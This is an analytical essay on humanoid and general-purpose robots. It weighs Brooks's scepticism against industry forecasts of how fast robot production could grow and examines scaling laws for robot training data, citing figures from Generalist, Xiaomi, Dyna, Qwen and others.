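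Physical Intelligence takes a better approach by putting a general model into whatever body suits the job. The evidence for this approach is newer than Brooks's essay and comes from π0.7, which folded shirts with unfamiliar robot arms, and from Google DeepMind's on-device model. If this keeps working, general-purpose robots could spread without humanoids becoming common.

Brooks expects the meaning of "humanoid" to change. He thinks that in fifteen years there will be plenty of "humanoid" robots with wheels for feet, one to three arms, and grippers or suction cups for hands. One of his own robots, Sawyer, may already fit that description, since it has a single arm and no legs. One Sawyer ran for 35,236 hours in an Oregon factory before it was retired in late 2025.

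### Four conditions at once

McKinsey argues that humanoids can't become ordinary co-workers until their makers have solved four problems: safety without fences, long running times, dexterity and mobility, and cost. It counts about 50 companies developing humanoids, of which fewer than ten have reached larger pilots or early commercial use.

All four problems must be solved. If each had a 70% chance of being solved by some date, and the chances were independent, the chance of solving all four by then would be only 24%. The true figure should be higher because the chances aren't independent. Large orders, for example, would cut costs and also pay for work on hands and batteries.

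McKinsey puts safety first among the obstacles to general-purpose robots. The humanoid robot Digit has all-round cameras and laser sensors, but in Amazon's warehouses it still has to work in areas partly separated from people. Standards bodies are still writing the safety rules for robots that balance. The roboticist Rodney Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres away from any full-size walking robot, because it can hit them hard if it falls. Larger robots are more dangerous when they fall because a robot twice as tall has about eight times the mass.

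The industry's short-term answer is to keep the robots apart from people, as factories have done with robot arms for decades. A commenter who appears to work for Digit's maker wrote under Brooks's essay that this was normal practice, and that 24 months was a conservative estimate for a robot that could safely leave its enclosure. There is no evidence yet that this plan will work. Fences also weaken the case for the human shape, since a company that has to keep people out of an area could install a specialised machine there. Care homes couldn't use fences. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) describes a care home with humanoids in 2036, and says this will stay fiction without progress on safety. Even in that scenario, the robots mostly fetch, carry and make beds. Brooks points out that carers also have to help people out of bed and onto the toilet, which a robot could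 do only if it were both strong and gentle.

Running time looks like a much easier problem. McKinsey says most humanoids last two to four hours on a charge, while shifts last eight to twelve, and suggests swapping batteries. Atlas now swaps its own. On Boston Dynamics' figures, a three-minute swap every four hours would take up little more than 1% of its working time, plus the walk to the station. Brooks claimed in January 2026 that humanoids' battery life was "measured in minutes rather than hours" and that they couldn't recharge themselves. The first claim was too harsh even by McKinsey's figures, and the second is out of date for Atlas, which can at least replace its own battery. These battery figures don't show how often the robots break down, which matters at least as much to a factory.

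McKinsey considers the dexterity gap wide, but not "a deal breaker" for early jobs such as transport and inspection. Brooks sees it as more serious because he thinks human-level dexterity is the whole reason to build a humanoid.

The remaining obstacle is cost. McKinsey puts today's prototypes at $150,000 to $500,000 each and says the price has to fall to between $20,000 and $50,000. Brooks doubts that robots can get cheaper the way computer chips did, by shrinking. A robot that lifts what people lift can't shrink much, and in remarks quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025) he guessed that smaller machines might cut the price to a quarter at best. That would bring a $150,000 robot down to $37,500, within McKinsey's range, but a $500,000 one only to $125,000. However, his argument covers only savings from size. Mass production and simpler designs can lower the price without shrinking the robot,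 and Musk's target of $20,000 to $30,000 depends on them. The Chinese company Unitree already sells humanoids for under $10,000, though McKinsey says they can carry almost nothing and have few safety features.

### How long machines take to spread

Brooks's latest argument would apply even if a good humanoid existed tomorrow. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, from August 2026, he says that a new idea takes ten to twenty years to become a solid laboratory demonstration. Software then typically takes another twenty years or more to spread, even though copies cost nothing, because businesses are slow to change how they work. Hardware takes longer still, and technologies that reshaped the economy did so only after more than fifty years of large-scale use. If he is right, optimists who expect robots to scale like software overestimate how quickly software itself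 spreads.

When a reader asked whether these periods were getting shorter, Brooks replied that people always believe their own time is different. That may be true, but it doesn't answer whether adoption has sped up. In his own scorecard, Brooks admits that he didn't foresee the growth in launches of the Falcon 9 rocket, built by Musk's company SpaceX. Launches grew by 38% a year for eight years, which he calls a very high rate for any complex technology. At that rate, a fleet of 10,000 robots would still take about 14 years to reach a million.

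Brooks held to his view in 2026. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, published in July, he writes that nobody has shown a robot that can get around almost any American home, with its steps and clutter. He also hasn't seen a repeatable demonstration of a robot helping an old person into bed, or a plausible one of a robot carrying a parcel from a van into a house. He calls many of the videos "humanoid theater", filmed in tidy sets with wide walkways. He doesn't discuss the Robot Olympics results, which are the strongest evidence against his earlier argument about touch.

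If anything, he has become more pessimistic. In 2018 he expected dexterous robot hands to be generally available between 2030 and 2040. He now predicts that the dexterity of robots in real use will remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036, though he allows that it may improve a great deal before then. This prediction is hard to prove wrong, because a robot with clumsy grippers could pack boxes as fast as a person, sell in large numbers and still have pathetic hands. A fairer test is his forecast that nobody will be able to buy, before 2030 and even at a high price, a robot that copes with nearly any American home.

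## The case that skill will spread quickly but machines only as fast as factories

Some forecasters agree with the optimists about how robots will learn and copy skills, but not about how quickly robots can be built. They expect good software to reach every compatible robot almost at once, but the number of robots to grow only as fast as people can build factories. For example, a speaker in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* points out that Waymo basically has working self-driving technology, but that it will take years before most taxis are driverless because factories take time to build.

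This view can still lead to dramatic forecasts. The most detailed version is *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough note by the research organisation Forethought on what happens when robot factories build more and better robot factories. Forethought expects this process to start later and move more slowly than a similar explosion in AI's thinking ability. A company can run millions of copies of an AI system as soon as it has trained one, whereas building millions of perfect humanoids would take years. But Forethought thinks the number of robots could eventually double within days or weeks. The forecast therefore depends heavily on the doubling time, and on whether it gets shorter or longer as the industry grows.

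### The arithmetic of doubling

Suppose that annual output doubles every *d* years. Factories make twice as many robots after *d* years and four times as many after 2*d* years. After *t* years, output has doubled *t*/*d* times:

annual output after *t* years = starting output × 2^(*t*/*d*)

If humanoid production starts at 50,000 a year and doubles every year, it reaches 51.2 million a year after ten years. If it triples every year, it passes 50 million in a little over six years, and if it doubles every two years, it takes twenty years to reach 51.2 million. The starting figure is round but plausible, since *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that companies built about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that output was doubling every six months.

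Robots also wear out. If a robot lasts *L* years, the working fleet is the output of the last *L* years. With yearly doubling and a life of three years, the fleet after ten years would be:

51.2 million + 25.6 million + 12.8 million = 89.6 million robots

If the robots lasted ten years, the fleet would still reach only about 102 million, because most robots in a fleet growing this fast are new. Durability matters much more once growth stops. If output then stayed at 51.2 million a year, the fleet would level off at 154 million robots with a three-year lifespan, or 512 million with a ten-year lifespan.

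The formula fits early American cars fairly well. FRED's *Automobile Registrations, Passenger Cars, Total for United States* lists 8.2 million cars in 1920, which is between five and six years' worth of the factory sales in Cain's *Motor-vehicle factory sales, by vehicle type*.

If each of the 89.6 million robots worked 4,000 hours a year at half a person's pace, they would replace about 90 million full-time employees. Working day and night at a person's full pace, they would replace nearly 400 million. Billions of people do physical work, so even ten years of uninterrupted doubling would leave people doing most of it.

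### People directed by AI

In Forethought's first stage, which needs no robots, manual workers would wear cameras and microphones, and an AI would watch them, advise each one and coordinate the whole site. Forethought estimates that output could rise about tenfold: twofold from bringing ordinary workers closer to the best, threefold from running every firm as well as the top ones, and twofold from office workers switching to manual jobs.

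That would let companies build robot factories much faster before robots could help, but the estimate looks too high. The factors overlap, because top firms are more productive partly thanks to better workers. Top firms often have better machines too, and an AI's advice can't replace a missing machine. *The Production Record*, a chapter of the official history of the US Army Air Forces, reports that the aircraft industry's output rose 2.6-fold between July 1941 and July 1944, from 1.05 to 2.70 pounds of airframe per worker per day. The industry had the incentive of a world war, and it adopted assembly lines and new precision tools over that period. A similar gain in robot factories would more than double their output, but it would happen only once.

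### Turning car factories into robot factories

The writer Benjamin Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, asks what would happen if carmakers switched to robots. He compares the two products by weight, and assumes that half the capacity is lost in the switch:

90 million cars × 1,500 kg × 50% ÷ 80 kg per robot ≈ 840 million robots a year

Todd rounds this to a billion and thinks the industry might get there in under five years. He calculates that without the car factories, it would take 17 years, starting from 10,000 robots and doubling every year. He also expects prices to drop. If costs fall by 20% with each doubling, as they did for solar energy, ten doublings would bring a $100,000 robot down to about $10,000.

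Weight is a crude measure of how hard something is to make. A reader of *How quickly could robots scale up?* on the forum LessWrong objected that a robot has more motors and joints than a car, and Todd agreed that he should have included a factor of two for this. That matters little in an estimate meant only to get the order of magnitude right. The five-year timeline is harder to defend, because going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion in that time means multiplying output tenfold every year. Todd conceded in the same discussion that even American wartime industry hadn't quite managed that.

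Todd's main precedent for converting car factories is the Second World War. Ford, the most famous carmaker to convert, planned a complete assembly line for B-24 bombers at Willow Run from the beginning, but had so much trouble adapting its car methods that it started production later than most other airframe makers. Willow Run eventually became the prime example of aircraft mass production. Americans also had to give up new cars, and factory sales fell from 3.8 million in 1941 to about a hundred in 1943, according to Cain's table. No peacetime government is likely to ask for that, although by Todd's estimate converting half the factories would still produce hundreds of millions of robots.

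Denain and Rivière, of the research group Epoch AI, looked at factories and parts separately. US carmakers can refit an assembly plant in six to ten months, as Ford did when it converted its Louisville plant to electric cars. Refitting saves little time in China, where a company can build a new factory in six to nine months. Making ten million humanoids a year would take roughly twenty factories the size of Tesla's in Texas and 40,000 to 120,000 people to run them, a small workforce for a global industry. Precision gearing is scarcer than factories or workers.

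They then imagine that robots become good enough for most manual jobs at the end of 2027, when factories are making about 200,000 humanoids a year. By the end of 2030, they consider 1.5 to 3 million a year clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million plausible, while anything above 15 million would need unusual luck. In the growth model, the first range means output doubling every nine to twelve months, and the second every six to eight. Both are extremely fast by industrial standards, but even 10 million a year is only a hundredth of Todd's billion. Their estimate is the better guide to the first few years because it includes the time needed to build factories and expand the supply of parts. But it leaves out robots that build robots and any help from superintelligent AI.

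### Robots that build robots

Companies already advertise the beginnings of this. The Chinese firm UBTECH opened a humanoid factory in Liuzhou on 12 September 2026 that can make 10,000 robots a year, one every ten minutes, according to Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026). At that pace, 10,000 robots take about 1,670 hours, or 208 eight-hour shifts, so running the line around the clock would yield over 50,000 a year if suppliers could keep up. For now, robots there assist with manufacturing, testing and storage, according to *China's UBTECH Opens World's First 10,000-Unit Humanoid Robot Factory* (Kanchwala, 2026), which cites the company's announcement. "Assist" could mean a small or large share of the work, and output per human worker rises steeply only once robots do nearly all of it.

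Forethought estimates how quickly fully automated factories could double the number of robots, using today's physical technology and plenty of cheap AI to control it. One method compares the value factories add each year with the value of their buildings and equipment. American manufacturers add about $2.60 a year for every $5.40 of buildings and equipment, so reproducing them would take about two years. Forethought thinks better management by AI could cut this to a year or less.

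The other method estimates how soon a robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night at twice the average worker's pace would do work worth six times as much, or $240,000 a year. At a price of $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. But doubling the number of robots in five months would mean building new factories within weeks, at enormous expense. Forethought therefore lengthens its estimate of the doubling time to one or two years, then shortens it to about a year because AI would replace the expensive human planners.

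*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out, however, that robots wouldn't have to finance their own successors, because such high returns would attract outside money. The limit would then be how fast anyone could build robots, which a payback period doesn't measure.

Forethought's own estimate of the doubling time also varies. It gives "about a year" in its calculations, but "a few years, rather than months or decades" for the real world. If output starts at 50,000 robots and doubles every year, it grows a thousandfold in ten years. If it doubles every three years, it grows only tenfold, to about 500,000.

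Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, uses a more thorough method to estimate that the whole industrial system could double roughly every year if AI and robots did all the work and nearly all output went into expansion. If people consumed half of the output, doubling would take 20 months. He bases the calculation on US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, such as the electricity and ore that go into aluminium, and assumes no new inventions beyond the AI itself.

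Today's economy is badly arranged for such growth because it makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 2* models the transition and finds that energy production takes about four years to double, then roughly two more to double again. The number of robots passes 20 million after around four years. In the model, tearing down or repurposing existing buildings and equipment speeds up energy growth by a few months at most, because most are either in use or unsuitable, like houses. This is a reason not to expect too much from repurposing old car factories, though robots in particular could still get a faster start.

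Binder's tables capture indirect needs well, such as the steel for the machines that make the machines, but they capture a single scarce part within a large industry less well. When a reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* suggested that computer chips might be the bottleneck, Binder was sceptical but admitted that his method could have hidden the problem.

The doubling time might also shrink as factories gain experience. Forethought guesses that the number of robots has to double between one and five times before their growth rate doubles. Suppose it takes three doublings, and the first three take a year each. The next three would take 18 months in total, and the three after that nine months. The number of robots would grow about 500-fold in just over five years, compared with nine years at a constant doubling time. If this pattern continued, there would be infinitely many doublings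 within six years, so some physical limit has to stop it earlier.

### How fast factories have grown before

Forethought cites smartphones, solar panels and electric cars as goods whose numbers doubled about every two years. Sales figures broadly support this for the years of fastest growth. Smartphone sales rose from 139 million in 2008 (Gartner, 2009) to 968 million in 2013 (Gartner, 2014) and 1.42 billion in 2015 (Gartner, 2016). IEA's *Global EV Outlook 2026* (2026) reports that electric car sales rose by about 3.5 million a year over five years to more than 20 million in 2025, which implies around 3 million in 2020. The aircraft figures below come from *Aircraft and Equipment*, a set of wartime statistics, and the car figures from Cain.

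| Product | Period | Units per year | Average doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| US cars | 1900–1910 | 4,100 to 181,000 | 1.8 years |
| US cars | 1910–1920 | 181,000 to 1.9 million | 2.9 years |
| US cars | 1920–1929 | 1.9 million to 4.5 million | 7.3 years |
| US military aircraft | 1940–1944 | 6,000 to 95,000 | 1.0 year |
| Smartphones | 2008–2013 | 139 million to 968 million | 1.8 years |
| Smartphones | 2013–2015 | 968 million to 1.42 billion | 3.6 years |
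| Electric cars | 2020–2025 | about 3 million to 20 million | about 1.8 years |

The worked example requires output to double every year for a decade, and none of these products did that. Aircraft came closest, but only for four years. Their output grew 3.2-fold in 1941 but by 12% in 1944. Planes also got bigger, so output grew faster by weight than by number, doubling about every nine months. Electric car sales have been rising by a fixed amount each year, so their percentage growth keeps falling.

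Growth usually slows when most people who want a product have one. Robots that could do almost any manual job would have a far larger market than cars had in the 1920s, so they might keep doubling for longer. The smartphone industry grew quickly even when it was already huge. But phone makers had an easier task, because they were largely replacing simpler mobile phones that they already made and sold.

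The aircraft programme also had to keep changing designs during mass production, a problem robot makers are likely to share. Manufacturers wanted the government to freeze its designs because mass production depends on standard parts, but air crews kept needing changes. The United States ended up with 28 centres for modifying finished planes, which employed more than 45,000 people at their peak. A company that builds a million robots with today's hands can update their software overnight, but it can't replace the hands as quickly.

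### What could change the doubling time

Advanced AI could remove some of the limits that held back wartime industry. The five leading airframe companies grew from an average of 3,500 employees in 1938 to over 100,000 in 1943, and the official history lists the time needed to build up management among the main limits on their growth. AI managers that could be copied like software would greatly ease that limit. Todd guesses that superintelligent AI could make industrial expansion two to ten times faster than in the past. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3* adds that production without people needs less equipment because it can leave out things like offices and driver's cabs.

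Factories would still take time to build. Binder thinks that robots working around the clock might build one in three to six months, which fits a doubling time of months, not weeks. Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for weekly doubling in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, and Forethought supports such speeds by pointing to fruit flies, which can double their numbers in days. But fruit flies find their raw materials ready-made in rotting fruit, while a robot economy would have to mine and smelt its own unless it had tiny machines that nobody can yet build.

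Energy is one of several things that could slow the growth, but it probably won't be a serious limit at first. At 300 watts each, Todd's figure for Tesla's Optimus, 90 million robots working nonstop would use less than 1% of the world's electricity, not counting the data centres that might control them. Energy matters more when the whole economy has to double, since power stations are expensive and slow to build.

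If each had a battery the size of Figure 03's, a billion robots a year would need 2.3 billion kilowatt-hours of batteries, slightly more than the 2 billion that Denain and Rivière say the world already makes each year. In the LessWrong discussion, Todd mentioned a suggestion that this many robots would need ten times current lithium production, which looks too high. But battery production would still have to roughly double to supply robots as well as cars.

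Permits could matter more. A large factory takes at least two years to build in most Western countries and less than a year in China, presumably in part because of planning rules. Binder expects regulation to slow the spread of robots but not to stop it, because any country that allowed them would become much richer than its neighbours.

In *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), the economists Jones and Tonetti argue that "weak links" will restrain growth, because automating most tasks helps less than expected if production still depends on the rest. Binder replies that if people had to do only one task in twenty, the workers freed from the other nineteen could move to it, and output could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. This assumes those workers can learn the remaining task quickly, but training them to make precision tools, for example, could take years.

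Sufficient demand is the assumption that forecasters can least take for granted. In his figure of a billion robots a year, Todd assumes that they can truly replace human workers, and he expects much lower sales if they are clumsy. Even a product that works well can lose buyers when governments change the rules. Electric car sales fell 8% year on year in the first quarter of 2026, although factories could have built more cars. Outlook Business attributes the fall largely to policy changes in major economies, including China's reintroduction of a purchase tax.

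## Does robot skill improve predictably with more data?

Companies have to pay for training data long before they know how skilled it will make their robots. A scaling law is meant to help by predicting a large training run's error or success from the amount of data, computing power or model size, using a formula fitted to the results of smaller runs. Developers of language models already use such formulas to decide how large a model to train. If these formulas also work for robots, a company could estimate in advance what a given level of skill will cost.

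Most scaling laws are power laws, which means that each time the data grows by some fixed factor, the error shrinks by another fixed factor. If ten times as much data cut the error by a fifth, a company with 1,000 hours of recordings could get that improvement by collecting 9,000 more. To cut the error by another fifth, it would need a further 90,000 hours, which could be too expensive even if the improvement were predictable.

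In 2024, Lin and colleagues found that a robot's ability to cope with unfamiliar objects and places followed a power law in the number of objects and places it had trained on, according to *The Curse of Precision* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026). More demonstrations in the same setting helped much less. *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) also cites a 2024 study of scaling by Sartor and Thompson. Companies have since collected enough data to test how robot skill scales with much larger datasets.

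### How fast the error falls

By November 2025, Generalist had 270,000 hours of recordings from thousands of homes, warehouses and workplaces. To find out what more data was worth, it pretrained versions of its GEN-0 model on different amounts of it. It then gave them all the same further training on 16 sets of tasks, such as building with Lego and packing fast food. The errors followed this formula:

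L(D) = (Dc / D)^α

L is the model's error when it predicts the next movement in recordings it wasn't trained on. D is the number of recorded movement sequences used in pretraining, and Dc and α are constants fitted to each set of tasks. The exponent α matters most because it sets how quickly the error falls as D grows. Halving the error would take four times as much data if α were 0.5, and 1,024 times as much if α were 0.1.

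Generalist used the formula to forecast how well a model would predict the movements for sorting, buttoning and hanging clothes after training on a billion sequences. It is safer to treat the formula as a good description of only the range that Generalist tested. It implies that enough data would bring the error arbitrarily close to zero, but some error will remain because two people rarely hang up a shirt in exactly the same way.

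The law also holds only if the model is large enough. GEN-0 models with one billion parameters stopped improving early on, while those with six or seven billion kept improving with more data. Xu and colleagues found the same problem when training a simulated robot to roll a ball to a target. More data brought no regular improvement with a small network, but with a larger one the results fitted a power law almost perfectly.

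Xiaomi collected over 100,000 hours of handheld gripper data, but in July 2026 *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* reported scaling runs on only about 20,000 of them, because computing power was limited. The runs therefore don't show how much the other 80,000 hours helped. The researchers trained a five-billion-parameter model on an eighth, a quarter, a half and all of the 20,000 hours. With the two smaller amounts, the error on unseen recordings fell and then rose again, a sign that the model was overfitting, or memorising its training examples. With the two larger amounts, the error kept falling. Adding data helped more than enlarging the model, so the researchers concluded that data was the main bottleneck.

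Dyna Robotics, whose robots work in hotels, restaurants and laundromats, ran the largest of these tests. It trained its Dyna-2 model on 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and one million hours of video filmed from people's own point of view. gmagazine gives the formula from the company's technical report, with D in hours:

error = 0.0691 × D^(−0.0184)

The exponent is tiny, so a thousand times as much data reduced the error in predicting people's movements only from 0.062 to 0.054. At this rate, Dyna would need more than 20 quadrillion times as much data to halve the error. On recordings of robots, which the model had never trained on, the error fell faster, from 0.180 to 0.117.

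Zholus and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, studied computing power instead of hours of data. Their RoboJEPA is a world model, which predicts how a scene will change if the robot makes a particular movement. To do a task, the computer tries out many possible movements inside the model and picks those that should bring the scene closest to a picture of the goal. The team trained versions with between 22 million and 8 billion parameters on public recordings from 12 kinds of robot, including 6,692 hours with the robot's movements. They found:

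L(C) = E + A × C^(α − γ ln C)

C is the number of arithmetic operations in training, and E is a floor that more computing can't get below. A, α and γ are fitted constants, and γ allows the rate of improvement to change as C grows. The researchers fitted the formula to models of up to two billion parameters, then checked it on the four- and eight-billion-parameter models. On real-robot recordings, its error was about 0.0006, compared with 0.002 for an ordinary power law. This check is better evidence of predictability than fitting a curve to known results, but it wasn't fully blind, because the researchers chose the formula from four candidates based on how well it predicted those two larger models.

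The law also predicts that the improvement is nearly over. With the constants fitted for real robots, increasing computing from 10^20 to 10^23 operations lowers the predicted error from about 0.29 to 0.22, which is about the lowest the law allows. Zholus and colleagues trained their models repeatedly on the same recordings, and they think further progress will probably require more data, and more varied data. But the minimum error dropped when they trained the models to predict ten steps ahead instead of two, so it isn't fixed.

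### What lower error is worth in completed tasks

Customers pay for finished tasks, so tests on real robots are more useful. Generalist ran these tests blind, so the testers didn't know which model they were judging. More pretraining raised the average success rate even when each model then got only 5.6 hours of data on the tasks themselves. The highest success rates, up to 99%, required both the full pretraining data and more than 550 hours of task data.

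Xiaomi put its robots in rooms they had never seen and had them store shoes, pack bags, and tidy tables and sofas. The post-training data included these four tasks, but not these rooms or objects. The success rates come from *Xiaomi-Robotics-1*:

| Pretraining data | Success rate | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 74% |
| 2,500 hours | 53% | 47% |
| 10,000 hours | 69% | 31% |
| 20,000 hours | 75% | 25% |

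The last doubling of the data cut failures by about a fifth. If every further doubling did the same, the robot would reach 90% success at around 400,000 hours of data and 99% at over 600 million. This forecast is based on only four tasks, and the real numbers could be very different. Still, it shows why a company might do better to collect task-specific data for the last few percentage points, as Generalist did, than to wait for gains from more pretraining.

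Model size had a larger effect on the failure rate than on prediction error. A fourfold increase, from 2.6 to 10.5 billion parameters, cut failures from 39% to 21%. Xiaomi got about the same proportional reduction from eight times as much data. A company that looked only at prediction error might have spent too little on larger models.

In a separate test, Xiaomi trained the model on four new tasks: packing a phone, loading laundry, refilling a printer and packing a box. With 36 hours of extra data in total, it succeeded in 75% of 40 attempts, compared with 40% for π0.5, an earlier model from Physical Intelligence. Xiaomi ran the tests for both models.

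Xiaomi's model had more mixed results in simulation. On RoboCasa365, a set of simulated kitchen tasks, it succeeded in 57.4% of attempts, up from a previous best of 46.6%. It managed 80% on single skills but only 32% on multi-step tasks that weren't in its training data. On RoboDojo, a harder test, it scored 20.07 against a previous best of 13.07, but completed only 14% of attempts. It almost always failed on open-ended instructions. These comparisons show that the model was better than its rivals, but not that its skill will keep growing at a predictable rate.

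Dyna-2's results show that prediction error and success are only loosely connected. Dyna gave each version up to ten hours of robot data per task and tested it on 14 tasks. As the video grew from 1,000 to a million hours, the average score rose from 20% to 28%, 45% and then 53%, while the error in predicting people's movements barely changed. The robot never managed to turn a key in a lockbox with 100,000 hours of video or less, but succeeded 90% of the time with a million. Nobody could have predicted that from the first three results, even though the average score improved fairly steadily.

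Dyna Robotics (2026) advertised a rise in success "from 20% to 80–90%" on high-precision manufacturing tasks. The newsletter topicqueue, in *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames*, points out that the figure comes from a single task, and that Dyna designed, ran and scored the tests itself. However, Dyna also measured prediction error for robots on 39 tasks, 27 of which come from a public dataset, so outsiders could check part of that result.

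Zholus and colleagues found that, on simple reaching tasks, models with more training moved a robot arm better, as their lower error suggested. But when the arm had to go around a kitchen appliance, a 300-million-parameter model beat one with a billion parameters. The researchers attributed this to training on short predictions, and the expected pattern returned once they trained the models to predict further ahead. Pushing an object towards a target was harder still, and no model managed it with less than about 10^22 operations of training.

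A model can lower its average error a lot by improving on the easy parts of a task and still fail just as often, because the average counts every moment of a recording equally. A robot can be a centimetre off while it reaches across a table and still succeed, but it may drop the cup if it is a few millimetres off when its gripper closes.

Tasks also have more than one solution, so a model that reaches for a mug's rim instead of its handle can get a large prediction error even if its grasp works. Generalist therefore also measures whether a model's movements stay close to something a person might have done. It found that models with high prediction error can still be a good starting point for reinforcement learning if they do well on this second measure, because they tend to produce several ways of doing a task.

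Finally, a prediction test on recordings starts each step from a situation that a person reached. A working robot has to continue from wherever its own mistakes leave it, and small errors can build up until its situation no longer resembles anything in its training data. Xu and colleagues found that the error in predicted movements wasn't a reliable guide to success, so they measured success directly.

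### Data from different robots

Another complication is that robot datasets record the same movement in different ways. One might record the angles of seven joints and another the position of a gripper relative to the robot's base. The *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, tests whether more data still helps when a model learns from such a mixture.

The team trained models on between 1% and 100% of its data, using three ways of recording movements. The simplest kept each robot's own numbers and filled the empty places with zeros. Another assigned joints, grippers and hands to fixed places, so that the number in a given place always meant the same kind of thing. The most thorough also described the gripper's motion as seen from the camera, so that "five centimetres to the left" was recorded in much the same way for any robot.

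The researchers then measured the error on 154 tasks that were not in the training data. For both matched formats, the error fell steadily as the data grew. For the unmatched format, the error in predicting gripper movements was higher and changed erratically as data was added. In a simulated test with unfamiliar backgrounds, lighting and clutter, success rose steadily with more data only for the most thorough format, reaching 50% or 57% depending on how the computer controlled the arm.

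Qwen's result supports a scaling law only for data that has first been made consistent. This fits Brooks's point about first putting the raw signal into a suitable form, though he was thinking mainly of touch.

The same experiment shows that a test can hide the benefit of more data. When the simulated scenes looked like the ones used for final training, none of the formats showed a clear improvement from extra pretraining. A model can do well on such a test by memorising familiar patterns. In a case topicqueue describes, someone rebuilt a small world model called LeWorldModel. The original developers' model scored 84% under one of their two published test procedures, 14% under the other, and 8% after a change in how the goal was set. Success rates from different companies are therefore hard to compare, even when the tasks sound alike.

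### Why precision is expensive

Factories often need a robot to do one familiar job very accurately. Xu and colleagues, most of them at Tsinghua University, simulated a robot arm that had to push a square peg into a square hole. They varied the clearance between peg and hole from 4 to 10 millimetres, which is generous compared with the sub-millimetre tolerances they have in mind for industry. Across this and two other simulated tasks, they trained over 100 models and found:

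log N = m / (P − c) + n

N is the number of demonstrations the robot needs to reach a chosen success rate, and P is the clearance in millimetres. The constant c is the tightest clearance the system could ever manage. As P gets close to c, the fraction grows without limit, and so does the amount of data. For a 50% success rate on the peg task, m is 8.59, n is 7.62 and c is 2.35 millimetres. At a clearance of 5 millimetres, this gives:

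log N = 8.59 / (5 − 2.35) + 7.62 = 10.86, so N ≈ 52,000

The logarithm has to be the natural one, because a base-10 logarithm would give over 500 million demonstrations even for the loosest hole. The researchers also fitted a separate power law to the failure rate at each clearance, and it gives noticeably lower numbers:

| Clearance | Demonstrations for 50% success, precision law | Demonstrations for 50% success, separate power laws |
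|---|---|---|
| 10 mm | 6,300 | 3,000 |
| 5 mm | 52,000 | 24,000 |
| 4 mm | 370,000 | 47,000 |

All of these figures appear to be extrapolations, since the researchers' example datasets range from 200 to 2,000 demonstrations. The two methods differ by a factor of eight at 4 millimetres, so the exact numbers deserve little trust, but the number of demonstrations needed rises steeply under both. The precision law gives over a billion demonstrations for a 3-millimetre clearance, which is also outside the range the researchers tested.

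Higher reliability likewise requires many more demonstrations. According to the separate power laws, cutting the failure rate to a tenth (from 10% to 1%, say) would take about 25 times as many demonstrations at 10 millimetres, 720 times as many at 5 millimetres and over 180,000 times as many at 4 millimetres. If real factories showed a similar pattern, more data alone would not be an affordable way to automate precise assembly.

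The value of c depends on the whole system. When Xu and colleagues removed the camera on the robot's wrist, c rose from 2.35 to 3.85 millimetres. When they changed the demonstrations, it fell to 1.27. The original demonstrator, a computer program, made two small corrections at the edge of the hole before inserting the peg. It was very reliable, but its demonstrations were hard to learn from because almost the same view could come before a correction or an insertion. The replacement pushed the peg straight in. It failed about half the time at 5 millimetres, but the researchers trained only on its successes. According to their law, no number of the original demonstrations could have achieved this improvement.

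Real robots may avoid part of this difficulty. The study covers only imitation learning in simulation, and Physical Intelligence used a few dozen corrected attempts to teach a real robot a gentler touch on an espresso machine. But real robots also show signs of it. The *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* describes a two-armed robot that received 20 demonstrations of inserting a screw, then failed in all ten attempts. Another robot running the same model stacked three blocks every time but fitted a disc into a slot in only two of five attempts.

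### Closing the gap in hours

Goldberg's 100,000-year data gap comes to 876 million hours. The largest collections are still tiny by comparison:

| Model | Main source of data | Hours | Years, recorded nonstop |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJEPA | public robot recordings | 6,692 | 0.8 |
| Qwen-RobotManip | public robot recordings and human video | 38,100 | 4 |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | handheld grippers | 100,000 | 11 |
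| GEN-0 | recording devices and robots | 270,000 | 31 |
| GEN-1 | wearable devices | 500,000 | 57 |
| Dyna-2 | human video | 1,000,000 | 114 |

(Dyna's own figure of 170 years counts only the hours when a person is awake.)

Some of these hours are also less useful than others. About 65% of Qwen's data came from 1,933 hours of human video, which software converted for 15 different robots. The converted versions help a model learn how different arms move, but they repeat the tasks in the original video.

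In November 2025, Generalist was adding a little over 10,000 hours of data a week. At that pace, it would need almost 1,700 years to reach 876 million hours. But its collection nearly doubled in the following five months. If it kept doubling every six months from half a million hours, it would get there in about five and a half years, though the final six months alone would take about 420,000 people recording full-time.

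The money might be easier to find than the people. At an assumed $10 an hour, all 876 million hours would cost about $9 billion. Tesla spent $2.76 billion on research and development in the third quarter of 2026 (易, 2026, *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*), and at that rate it would spend more than $9 billion in a year. The main difficulty is that nobody knows whether robots need 876 million hours, a hundredth of that or far more.

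Human video is probably the cheapest way to get more hours of training data. Qwen's software tracks a person's fingertips and places an imaginary gripper between the thumb and a point near the index and middle fingers. It then erases the hand from the video and draws a robot arm in its place. People move faster than teleoperated robots, so it also slows the recordings down, in one collection to a quarter of the original speed. In the team's hardest simulated test, adding the converted video raised success modestly, from 54.7% to 58.7%, while the same amount of unconverted video raised it only to 55%.

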